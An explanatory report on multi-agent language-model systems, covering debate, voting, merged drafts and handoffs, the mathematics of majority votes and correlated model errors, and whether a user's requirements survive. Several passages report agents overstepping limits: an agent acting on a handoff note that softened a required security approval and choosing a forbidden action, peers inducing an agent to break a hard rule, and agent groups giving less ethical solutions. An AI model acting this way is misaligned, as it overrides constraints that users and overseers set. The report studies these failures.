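# Whether a user's objective survives when many language-model agents debate, vote and merge their outputs

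## How several agents turn one request into one answer

A language model produces text in reply to text, and most people know it as a single assistant that gives one reply to each request. A multi-agent system uses several copies of a model, or several different models, to answer the same request. Each running copy is an agent, with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. The agents work separately or read one another's work, and some procedure then reduces their outputs to one answer for the user. The company Anthropic describes such a product in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, in which one agent plans the research and then creates others that search in parallel. Anthropic wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that interactions between agents could plausibly come to exceed those that involve people.

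A user's objective consists of the goal of their request, the constraints on reaching that goal, and the range of answers that would satisfy it. Passing the request through several agents can improve the answer, but it can also change or lose any part of the objective.

Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several instances of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again over several rounds to reach a common answer. In mixture-of-agents, models draft replies separately and another model writes a combined one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that the combination beat the best single models of the day on tests of general helpfulness. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent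 Debate Strategies*, counted 14 debate studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, though their search stopped in July of that year. More critical studies have appeared since 2025. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied debates that get worse as they go on, and *HiddenBench* (2025) tested whether agents pool facts that only one of them holds. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did better on such tasks when both sides got the same amount of reasoning text. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that, with small models and a fixed budget, drawing several answers and voting did as well as debate or better. But according to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), comparisons at equal budgets can favor debate at some budgets and voting over one model's repeated answers at others.

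### One request, four arrangements

Suppose a user asks where to take their father in town on Saturday afternoon, and says the place must have no steps because he uses a wheelchair. The goal is a pleasant afternoon, and step-free access is a hard constraint. A dozen places might be suitable. The town also has a famous castle that every guidebook lists first, but visitors can enter it only by a flight of stairs.

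The simplest arrangement is a vote. Five agents answer without seeing one another's work, and a program counts the answers. Two agents name the castle. The other three name the botanical garden, the art museum and a river cruise, all of them step-free. Majority vote, as Motger and colleagues describe it, takes the answer that the most agents chose, so the castle wins with two votes. The final answer breaks the constraint even though three of the five agents respected it, because those three split their votes. The count also ignores reasons, so a note from the museum agent about the castle stairs would not affect the result.

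A system has to decide which answers are the same before it can count votes. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a small web tool that asks 12 models for their top three of anything and adds up the results. When one model answers "Rock of Cashel" and another "Cashel Rock", a further model identifies them as the same Irish castle. The decision is harder in the outing example, where one agent might say "the castle" and another "the castle gardens". The gardens could have their own level entrance, and merging the two answers would erase that important difference. Numbers and multiple-choice letters rarely raise this problem, so they are best suited to voting. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, 46.4% of the 97 debate designs that state a rule for settling the answer use a majority vote, and the practice is concentrated in mathematics and reasoning.

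In a debate, the agents first answer alone, which is round 0, and then read each other's answers and answer again. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) contrasts voting over repeated samples, which is parallel, with debate, where each round builds on the outputs before it. The two castle agents can now read the line about the stairs. If they check it against the request and change their answers, the debate has corrected the group's choice. But debate can also lead the group away from the request. The castle agents may write at length and with confidence, the museum agent may give way, and the group then unanimously recommends the castle. Or the agents may start comparing the castle's guided tours and spend the remaining rounds ranking them.

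How much survives from round to round depends on what each agent gets to read. In 86.1% of the 151 debate designs Motger and colleagues examined, agents receive one another's messages word for word. Even a complete message may leave out the reasons. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* prompts each debater to think in private and output only the final answer, so a critic reading "the museum" would learn nothing about stairs. Memory can also be limited. In one of the two set-ups Becker and colleagues used, agents could see only one previous turn and the solution that had last won the vote. By round 3, they would no longer see a warning from round 1 unless an agent had repeated it.

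A debate also needs a way to end. The agents can vote, or a separate judge model can decide. Under a consensus rule, the agents continue until they accept one shared answer or reach a round limit. When comparing studies, it helps to check which method each one used, because Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found it sometimes unclear whether different papers use the terms "consensus" and "majority voting" in the same way.

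A third arrangement merges replies instead of counting them. Several agents draft replies separately, and a synthesizer, a model that reads all the drafts, writes the final one. Wang and colleagues call the drafting models proposers and the synthesizer an aggregator, and they stack the process in layers, each working from the previous layer's drafts. In the prompt, they tell the synthesizer that some drafts may be biased or incorrect and ask for a single refined reply. Every layer also receives the user's original request, so a synthesizer can catch the castle stairs even when no draft mentions them, if it knows about them and checks.

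An agent that merges drafts can also combine the museum from one with the garden café from another, which a vote cannot do. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared writing a new answer with picking the best existing one. Writing did far better on open-ended research tasks, where the good material was scattered across attempts, and it could sometimes produce a correct solution from attempts that were each wrong. But a combined plan can break a constraint that neither draft broke. The museum and the garden may both be step-free, for example, while the path between them is a staircase. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) gives a minimal example of this problem. One branch of agents decides whether a switch is on, another chooses a level from 0 to 2, and a rule forbids level 2 while the switch is on. The request also states a preference for level 2 wherever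 the rules allow it. Each branch's choice can be legal by itself while the pair is illegal, especially if the second branch receives the preference but not the rule.

The last arrangement is a chain of handoffs, in which each agent passes on a summary, plan or note instead of the full record. Motger and colleagues do not count this as debate, since the agents do different parts of the job and never discuss it. Any system with a planning agent has at least one handoff, from the planner to whoever carries out the plan. In the outing example, the first agent reads the user's message and writes a brief: Saturday afternoon, with father, accessible venue preferred. The second agent searches, puts the castle at the top of its list and notes "limited access". The third buys two castle tickets. No agent was outvoted, and each did its own task reasonably well. But the first brief replaced "must" with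 "preferred", and no later agent had the user's message to compare it with.

### Four kinds of loss

The castle won in several of these stories, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one would not fix the others.

Agents can gradually diverge from the original task as they debate. Becker and colleagues call this problem drift and define it as a systematic decay in performance. In their illustration, an agent playing an English instructor introduces a logical error, the others agree without skepticism, and the group settles on a wrong solution. They used Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen2 7B, both well behind the models of late 2026. They measure drift by a fall in the answer's score between rounds, so they also count debates in which the agents stayed on the subject but reasoned badly.

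A requirement can stay in the text but stop being binding, as when a required accessible venue becomes "accessible venue preferred." In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it to an outside vendor, and that the approval is missing. The handoff note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. A search for the word "approval" would find it at every stage. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether information remains available and whether it still restricts what the next agent may do.

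If enough agents share a mistake, such as choosing the guidebooks' favorite castle, they can outvote an agent that is right. This can happen without any discussion or distorted note. Debate can also lead to the wrong answer, because the correct agent may give up its answer before the vote. The change is conformity if the agent would have kept its answer when reconsidering alone, and researchers can establish that only by also running the agent without its peers.

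Even when all the agents on a panel agree, their verdict may depend on what they read. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports on a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. In one case, nine AI systems acting as the deciding editors read reviews by other AI systems, and all nine recommended a paper that the conference had rejected. When given the human reviews, most of the nine agreed with the conference. Across all submissions, the nine unanimously contradicted the actual decision 11.2% of the time with AI reviews and 5.8% of the time with human reviews. Conferences also make mistakes, so these figures measure disagreement with human decisions and are only a rough measure of error.

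Finally, a range of good answers can shrink to one. Magic Numbers gives an example in which models were asked about colors for an adult's bedroom. One proposed terracotta, and all the others proposed green, cream or greige. A vote would eliminate terracotta. How much is lost that way is debatable, and the tool's maker thinks that outlying answers are more often interesting than right. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report a greater loss from merging, with blended answers keeping only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. Narrowing the options is what a user needs when they want one restaurant for tonight. It becomes a loss when the user asked for options, or when the surviving option is the one most models give first and suits this user worse than one that was dropped.

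Agreement among agents is often harmless, and some of it is the reason for using several agents. When the museum agent's remark about the stairs leads two other agents to change their answers, the group agrees more and serves the request better. A handoff that leaves out the castle's opening hours loses nothing once the castle is off the list. The degree of agreement alone cannot distinguish these cases from the bad ones. In the study that Newsroom America describes, models that read one another's reviews gave more similar ratings, but those ratings matched human ratings no better than before.

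### A correct answer and a preserved objective

Most published studies measure something narrower than the user's objective. In most of the papers Tillmann reviewed, "problem-solving" means answering a benchmark task, and researchers compare the result with a stored correct answer. Motger and colleagues also found that studies concentrate on general knowledge, mathematics and formal reasoning, where correctness is easy to score. For legal reasoning, negotiation or creative writing, researchers use weaker measures, often another language model acting as judge.

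This hardly matters on an arithmetic problem. The user wants the one right number, so an answer key captures nearly the whole objective, whereas the Saturday outing has no answer key. Tests with answer keys are good evidence about majorities that outvote a correct agent. They provide little evidence about whether a "must" remains a requirement, and none about variety, because a question with one right answer has no variety to lose.

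A result can also pass its checks even though the user's objective has been lost. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which three agents prepare a software deployment. One relays the requirement to use a particular verified container image (a packaged copy of the software). Another, working from different information, names a different image. The third merges their work into a complete, valid configuration file that passes every outcome check but omits the verified image.

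Sun and colleagues found that an acceptable final action can hide a defective handoff note. They took 64 such notes, most of which no longer presented a missing approval as binding, and had another agent act on each one twice. It chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Adding a prompt to check authorization cut that to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes were still defective, and the next agent to rely on one without such a prompt would inherit the defect. A single score can also miss a conflict between aims. Researchers at Anthropic simulated a consultancy and a software team with groups of agents and found that their solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's, so a study that scored only effectiveness would have recorded an improvement.

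Answer keys can also penalize output that would satisfy the user. Becker and colleagues scored summaries, translations and paraphrases by their similarity to a reference text, and they often saw agents proposing small changes of wording. Such a change can lower the score even when the user would have been happy with either version. Preference tests do not score similarity to a fixed reference. Wang and colleagues had a GPT-4-based evaluator compare replies with GPT-4's own on 805 instructions typical of real use. This comes closer to measuring whether the user would be pleased, but a well-written reply suggesting an afternoon at the castle could still win if the evaluator does not know about the stairs.

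Direct measures of the objective are rarer, and each covers only part of it. To measure constraint retention, Mazumder and colleagues gave one agent a hard rule, had its peers invite it to break the rule, and used a judge model to count the share of turns in which it did. They also planted an identifier in one agent's material and recorded how far down the chain the exact string traveled. They tested four small or inexpensive models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT 4.1 mini. Tests such as IFEval, one of the ten datasets Becker and colleagues used, measure instruction following with instructions a program can check, such as a length limit. To measure variety, researchers compare outputs with one another. Magic Numbers scored each model's top three against the consensus of the other eleven, with full credit for the same item in the same place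 and half credit for the same item elsewhere. The scores ran from 0.32 for Claude Haiku to 0.59 for DeepSeek, but they show only how similar the answers were, not whether any were good. Researchers still need a judge model's opinion or, better, a person's to find out whether the father would enjoy his afternoon.

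## What mathematical models predict about voting and debate

If a question has exactly one right answer, we can calculate how often a vote will be right from how often each agent is right. The oldest result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century. Under the theorem, majority voting improves with more voters, provided each voter is better than random and the voters err independently (Bugaud, 2026, *Hidden Clones*).

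If five agents vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time independently of the others, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. That is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three agents are right (30.9%), exactly four are (36.0%) and all five are (16.8%). If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. A majority vote picks the likelier answer more often than a single agent does, so it lowers accuracy when each agent is more likely to be wrong than right.

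A real set of questions will usually contain some of each. Suppose half are of the easier kind and half of the harder kind:

| Agents | Easier questions | Harder questions | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

More votes help at first and then hurt. Accuracy on the mix peaks at 11 agents, and at around 40 it is back to the 55% that one agent scores alone. The jury theorem favors a bigger panel only when agents do better than chance on each question. An average of 55% over a benchmark doesn't establish that, because it can include questions on which agents do worse than chance.

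In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove a version for questions with several options. If the right answer is the single likeliest one, a large enough panel will almost always choose it, even without a majority of the votes. The guarantee requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap in probability between the right answer and the runner-up. With four options, a right answer at 40% and a runner-up at 30%, that means more than 400 agents. The paper also gives a bound for smaller panels whose agents are right more than half the time. For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees only a 33% chance that the vote is right, although the true chance is 83.7%. These theorems establish whether voting helps or hurts, but they are of little use for predicting how well a panel of five will do.

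### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents built on the same model, or on models trained with similar data, will tend to fail on the same questions. A standard formula shows how much this costs. Score an agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Let v be the variance of that score and r the correlation between any two agents' scores. The sum of n scores has n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, so the average score has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent agents the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

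m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine agents with r = 0.5 have 9/(1 + 4) = 1.8 effective votes, and a hundred have 1.98. The denominator equals nr + (1 − r), which is larger than nr whenever r is between 0 and 1, so the effective number of votes stays below n/(nr), or 1/r. At r = 0.5, that limit is two votes, however many agents are on the panel. Bugaud used a different calculation and estimated that 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters on one benchmark.

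The effective number describes how much the panel's average score varies. It does not give the majority's accuracy, and the mixed questions above show how far the two can part. Agents there err independently on any one question, but across the whole set they are right together on the easier ones and wrong together on the harder ones. Their accuracies lie 0.15 either side of 0.55, so r is 0.15² divided by 0.55 × 0.45, which is exactly 1/11. As the panel grows, its effective votes rise steadily toward 11 while its accuracy peaks and then sinks to 50%. (That the peak also falls at 11 agents is a coincidence.)

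Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the error that remains with unlimited voters. In their model, each agent has a hidden score on every question, part of it common to all agents and part its own. The agent errs when the score falls below a threshold. If each agent has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, even the best possible rule for combining the answers errs with probability

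Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 70% of the time and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 22.9%, a modest improvement on the 30% error of one agent. (This ρ is a correlation between hidden scores, so it is not interchangeable with r.) The common part of the score works like the difficulty of the question. On a hard enough question it pushes most agents below the threshold at once, and then the count of answers points the wrong way however many agents there are.

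Correlation between agents' errors also changes which agents to pick. Turkmen and colleagues prove that the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate agents if their errors are independent. A less accurate agent that fails on different questions from the others can improve the panel more than a more accurate one when errors are correlated.

### Debate as counting

A vote takes the answers as they are, whereas debate lets agents change them. Choi and colleagues model the change as a form of counting. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After reading its peers, it adds one count for each answer it has read. The starting counts stand for what the model believed before the debate, and larger ones make an agent harder to move. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities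 from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts as its parameters. On average this gives the same shares.)

Suppose an agent starts with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It then reads the answers of two peers, each right with probability 2/3.

- Both peers are right with probability 4/9. The counts become 4 and 1, and the belief rises to 4/5.
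- One peer is right with probability 4/9. The counts become 3 and 2, and the belief falls to 3/5.
- Neither peer is right with probability 1/9. The counts become 2 and 3, and the belief falls to 2/5.

Weighting the three beliefs by their probabilities gives 16/45 + 12/45 + 2/45 = 30/45, which is 2/3 again. A single debate can raise or lower the belief, but the expected belief does not change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

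The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a line, each reading only its neighbors, generally do not. The proof shows that an agent's expected belief moves toward the average belief of the agents it reads. That average may be better or worse than the agent's own belief, so an uneven network does not by itself make debate beneficial.

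Even when debate leaves each agent's average chance of being right unchanged, it can lower the accuracy of the final vote. Suppose three agents each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. If they vote immediately, the majority is right 74.1% of the time. If each agent first reads all three answers, including its own, and then answers again, each is still right two thirds of the time, but the majority is right only 72.4% of the time. All three have updated on the same evidence and are more likely to be wrong together, so in this model it is best to vote before the discussion.

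Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks with answer keys, mostly using five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, both small models even by 2025 standards. With Qwen, an immediate vote averaged 76.9%. When each agent read every other agent's responses before the group voted, the average was 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, the two methods came within two points of each other, and both sets of results fit the theory.

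They also tracked the agents' mean accuracy over five rounds and described it as essentially flat. That is fair for most of the benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. A bigger problem is that the series starts at round 1, when, in their notation, agents have already read their peers' answers. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on the arithmetic questions, while the five agents' mean at round 1 was 54.0%. On grade-school math problems the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. If round 1 means what it does in the rest of the paper, most of the loss in accuracy came before the flat stretch, and a neutral model does not predict such a loss.

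The researchers also tried breaking the symmetry. They used the answer key to freeze any agent that had reached the right answer, which raised five-round accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. A working system has no answer key, so they then tried pulling agents toward the previous round's majority. This improved on ordinary debate, but average accuracy was still below that of an immediate vote.

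### The case for debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from a different assumption about what an agent learns from a peer's response and reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, agents are uncertain how to interpret the task, and each interpretation, or "latent concept", makes some responses more likely than others. For each interpretation, an agent multiplies together the likelihoods of its peers' responses. It then shifts its belief toward the interpretation that best explains them all.

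One mathematical model of debate rests on several assumptions. The right interpretation of the task offers the best chance of a right answer and fits the task better than any other, and no agent rules it out beforehand. Given an interpretation, the agents respond independently. At least one response in round 0 fits the right interpretation better than it fits any other. It follows from these assumptions that a set of responses that includes such a "seed" leads to better expected answers in the next round than a set without one, and that the debate's final answer is right more often than the initial majority vote.

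This result depends heavily on the seed assumption. For the earlier agent with counts of 2 and 1, belief rises on average from 0.67 to 0.70 when at least one peer was right, and falls to 0.40 when none was. Debates that include a right answer therefore go better than those that don't, even in a model where debate is neutral overall. Showing that debate helps in general requires averaging over the cases where no peer was right too.

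One good response may also not be enough to outweigh two bad ones. Under the updating rule of Hu and colleagues, if one response favors the right interpretation two to one and two others each favor a wrong one four to one, the combined evidence is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or eight to one in favor of the wrong interpretation. It is therefore safest to read the result about seeds as assuming that the rest of the panel stays the same. Debate also cannot strictly beat the initial vote on questions where that vote is already certain to be right.

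The paper's experiments had mixed results. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on tasks such as judging which of two replies is better, using models ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Debate beat the majority vote in 15 of 22 pairings of a model with a benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. The largest gain was 4.1 points and the largest loss 7.8, but most gaps were smaller than the reported standard errors. On one benchmark, either all seven agents or none were right in most debates by round 2. One would expect this pattern if discussion mainly produces agreement and whether that agreement is correct depends on how the debate began.

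Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories are compatible. In their view, debate is neutral when the agents are symmetric and corrective when some response carries better information than the rest. This seems right but incomplete, because the counting example shows that having a correct answer among the responses is not enough to make debate corrective. The agents also have to give that answer more weight than the wrong ones.

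In their own system, a leading agent answers alone unless its confidence is low, in which case it consults a peer. They prove that consulting raises accuracy by at least the product of three quantities: how often the leader is unsure, how often a consulted peer then gives a good response, and how much such a response raises the leader's accuracy. If those are 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain is at least 3 points. But the proof assumes that good responses raise the leader's accuracy and that consulting a peer with nothing useful to offer does no harm. It therefore assumes that agents can tell good responses from bad ones, which is the point in dispute.

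### Weighting by confidence

An agent might tell right answers from wrong ones by how confident its peers are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting model, except that an agent adds a peer's confidence to its counts instead of 1. If right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones, the expected belief in the right answer now rises from round to round.

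If right answers in the earlier example add a full count and wrong answers add half a count, the three possible beliefs become 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50, and their expected value rises from 0.67 to 0.71. If the weights are reversed, so that wrong answers come with more confidence, the expected value drops to 0.62. The mechanism that spreads good information will therefore spread bad information if the agents are most confident when they are wrong.

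The proof has a gap. In calculating the expected share of confidence that falls on right answers, it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which can differ. Suppose the agent with counts of 2 and 1 reads a single peer. The peer's right answers carry a weight of 0.01 or 1, equally often, and its wrong answers always carry a weight of 0.5. Right answers carry slightly more weight on average (0.505), which meets the stated condition, yet the agent's expected belief in the right answer falls from 66.7% to 66.3%. The theorem's main idea survives under a somewhat stronger condition, that right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence.

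Zhu and colleagues did not expect untrained models to meet the condition, since language models often sound sure when they are wrong. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched their accuracy, and to take account of their peers' confidence. In 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a test, the trained agents' debates beat an untrained majority vote. Some of that gain may come from the training's reward for correct answers. A fairer comparison is with agents trained to pick the best answer without the confidence reward. When both groups started their debates from similarly varied answers, the agents with the confidence reward again did better in 15 of 16 pairings, though sometimes by less than a point. The training also led agents to stop engaging with one another's reasoning and write only a final answer, so the researchers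 added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical".

The varied answers came from a second proposal in the same paper, which draws ten candidate answers and starts the debate with the five that differ most. For Qwen, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. The accompanying proof assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which is doubtful in a model based on counting answers. If eight of the ten candidates are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, five chosen at random will include four right answers on average, but the five most varied will include only three.

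### Reasons and requirements

In the counting model, an agent that writes "the museum, because the castle has a flight of stairs" adds one count for the museum, the same as an agent that writes only "the museum". Confidence weighting changes the size of the count, but the reason still has no effect. In Hu and colleagues' model, an agent can learn from the whole text of a response, including any reason it gives, but they do not model how the agent would check whether the castle really has stairs.

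In an example from Zhu and colleagues, five agents were asked which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two chose waning crescent, two chose full moon and one chose third quarter, which is correct. Third quarter also had the least total confidence, at 2, against 5 for waning crescent and 6 for full moon. Yet in a single round, one of the full-moon agents switched to third quarter and raised its confidence from 3 to 8, saying that the third-quarter agent's reasoning was particularly strong. In a model that only counts votes, this switch would have been the least likely. The reasoning it praised was partly wrong, so the example is not good evidence for or against debate, but it does show that the text of an argument can sway an agent in ways that a model of counts cannot capture.

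None of these models represents a user's constraints. Each assumes a fixed list of possible answers with a single right one, so it can't describe an outing that is pleasant but inaccessible. The Saturday outing has several suitable answers, and under the voting theorem this alone can make a larger panel worse for the user. Suppose each agent names the castle, which is not step-free, 40% of the time, and the garden, the museum and the river cruise 20% each. A single agent then suggests somewhere step-free 60% of the time. But the castle is the most likely single answer, so a large enough panel will almost always choose it, and the chance of a suitable outing falls to nearly zero.

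The same agents might do much better if they voted on the requirement first. The question "Does the castle have steps?" has one right answer, and the jury theorem applies if each agent is more likely than not to answer correctly. But someone has to decide to ask that question, and when several requirements are linked, the majority answers may contradict one another.

The benchmarks share this limitation. Only one of the seven that Choi and colleagues used for their main comparison concerned what people want. In it, agents had to pick which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. A single Qwen agent matched the human choice 47.7% of the time and a vote of five matched it 48.7%, both slightly worse than a coin toss, so there was hardly any signal for the vote to amplify. Choi and colleagues also tried debate on summaries of 30 news articles, scoring the best agent's summary by the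 words it shared with a reference. The scores barely changed over three rounds, but word overlap doesn't measure whether a summary contained what a particular reader had asked for.

All three debate models also assume that every agent works from the same question in every round. A planner that rewrites "must have no steps" as "accessible venue preferred" has changed the question before the first vote. An agent that receives only the rewritten brief has little reason to favor "must", and its peers, reading the same brief, have no better evidence to offer. Treating the two wordings as rival interpretations in the framework of Hu and colleagues is therefore unlikely to recover the original requirement. The castle may well be the right answer to the rewritten question, in which case independent errors or well-calibrated confidence would only make the panel choose it more reliably.

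## Surveys of whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how often voting models err on the same questions by asking many models the same questions separately and comparing their mistakes. No model sees another's answer, so any correlation between their mistakes comes from something the models share, such as training data, or from the questions themselves. The surveys below score answers against a key or human labels, and none measures whether models respect a user's constraints.

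### Separating shared mistakes from chance

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on error consistency, an older measure that corrects for this. Error consistency divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two 90% models match on 91% of questions, they score (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. But error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, so the paper's version compares the options that the models favor. By that measure, mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable.

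Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. The average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

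Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and counts only the agreement above that estimate. This shows whether two models are unusually alike. The agreement it subtracts also matters for voting, since a tempting wrong option can win the vote whether or not the models are unusually alike.

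The format of a test can also create patterns in which questions models get wrong. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After overall skill, the largest pattern followed the answer letter when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so it supports rotating options but does not explain shared errors in general.

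### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, built a test of 1,042 questions written mostly by law students and checked by legal experts. Of these, 305 are multiple-choice, with four options and one right answer. Fifteen models answered them without internet access. The models ranged from older open models such as Llama 3.3 70B to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

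| | Share right | Questions out of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% | 227 |
| Vote of all 15 | 84.3% | 257 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% | 276 |
| At least one model right | 98.4% | 300 |

When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is not corrected for chance, and the right correction depends on how it was calculated. If it is the average agreement between pairs of failing models, random choice would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random would average 67%, and a model that failed alone would count as 100%. The 87% is therefore hard to compare with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

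The vote's accuracy is clearer evidence that the models' mistakes are not independent. Fifteen independent voters, each right 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions, but the actual figure was 84.3%. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average model by almost ten points, so someone who doesn't know which model is best at Colombian law would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. This is true in comparison with Gemini, which got 19 more questions right than the vote.

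On 43 questions, at least one model gave the right answer and the vote did not return it. The researchers' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer is too generous, because fifteen programs guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions, slightly more than the 98.4% these models managed. When only one of the 15 models is right, it may have known the answer or been lucky. To score 98.4%, a user would have to always pick a model that is right, which more or less requires already knowing the answer. The gap between that score and the vote's is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could add. Recovering any of it takes information that the vote count does not contain, such as the text of the statute.

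All 15 models missed the same five questions, partly because of problems with the test. One question concerned a resolution that the models had not been given, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested doctrine. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", but models tended to choose a concrete option instead.

The researchers also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that capability affects these choices more than the maker does. But this measure includes agreement on correct answers, so some of the grouping only reflects the models' accuracy.

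### Questions that every model misses

A vote cannot return the right answer if no model gave it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong β, so 1 − β is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the models' answers can reach. This limit applies to votes and to routers, which send each question to one model. It does not apply when a debate or a synthesizer produces an answer that no model gave at first.

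Chen proves that β cannot be worked out from how often pairs of models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. Each model gets two wrong, and each pair of models shares exactly one wrong question. There are two ways this can happen:

- All three miss question 1, and each of them misses one other question alone. β is 25%.
- A different pair misses each of the first three questions, and nobody misses the fourth. β is zero.

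The correlation between every pair is the same in both cases, but the best possible selector would score 75% in the first and 100% in the second.

Chen's survey covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems with no answer options, every model missed the same 17, so β, the share of problems that all models missed, was 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same five. Both counts are small, and the 95% interval for the mathematics figure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

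On 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, at least one of 52 models was always right. Chen then removed the options from questions in the same set and had five language models grade the written answers. Of the 79 questions in this comparison, ten were missed by every model without options, and none with them. Removing the options also lowered average accuracy from 66% to 51%. Options allow lucky guesses, and among dozens of models at least one will usually guess right. The count of five questions that every model missed in the Colombian test may therefore understate how many no model could answer without guessing.

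Even where the ceiling is high, a system may not get near it. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and none reliably beat the best model. One router, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths, and picked the same model every time.

### What agreement is worth

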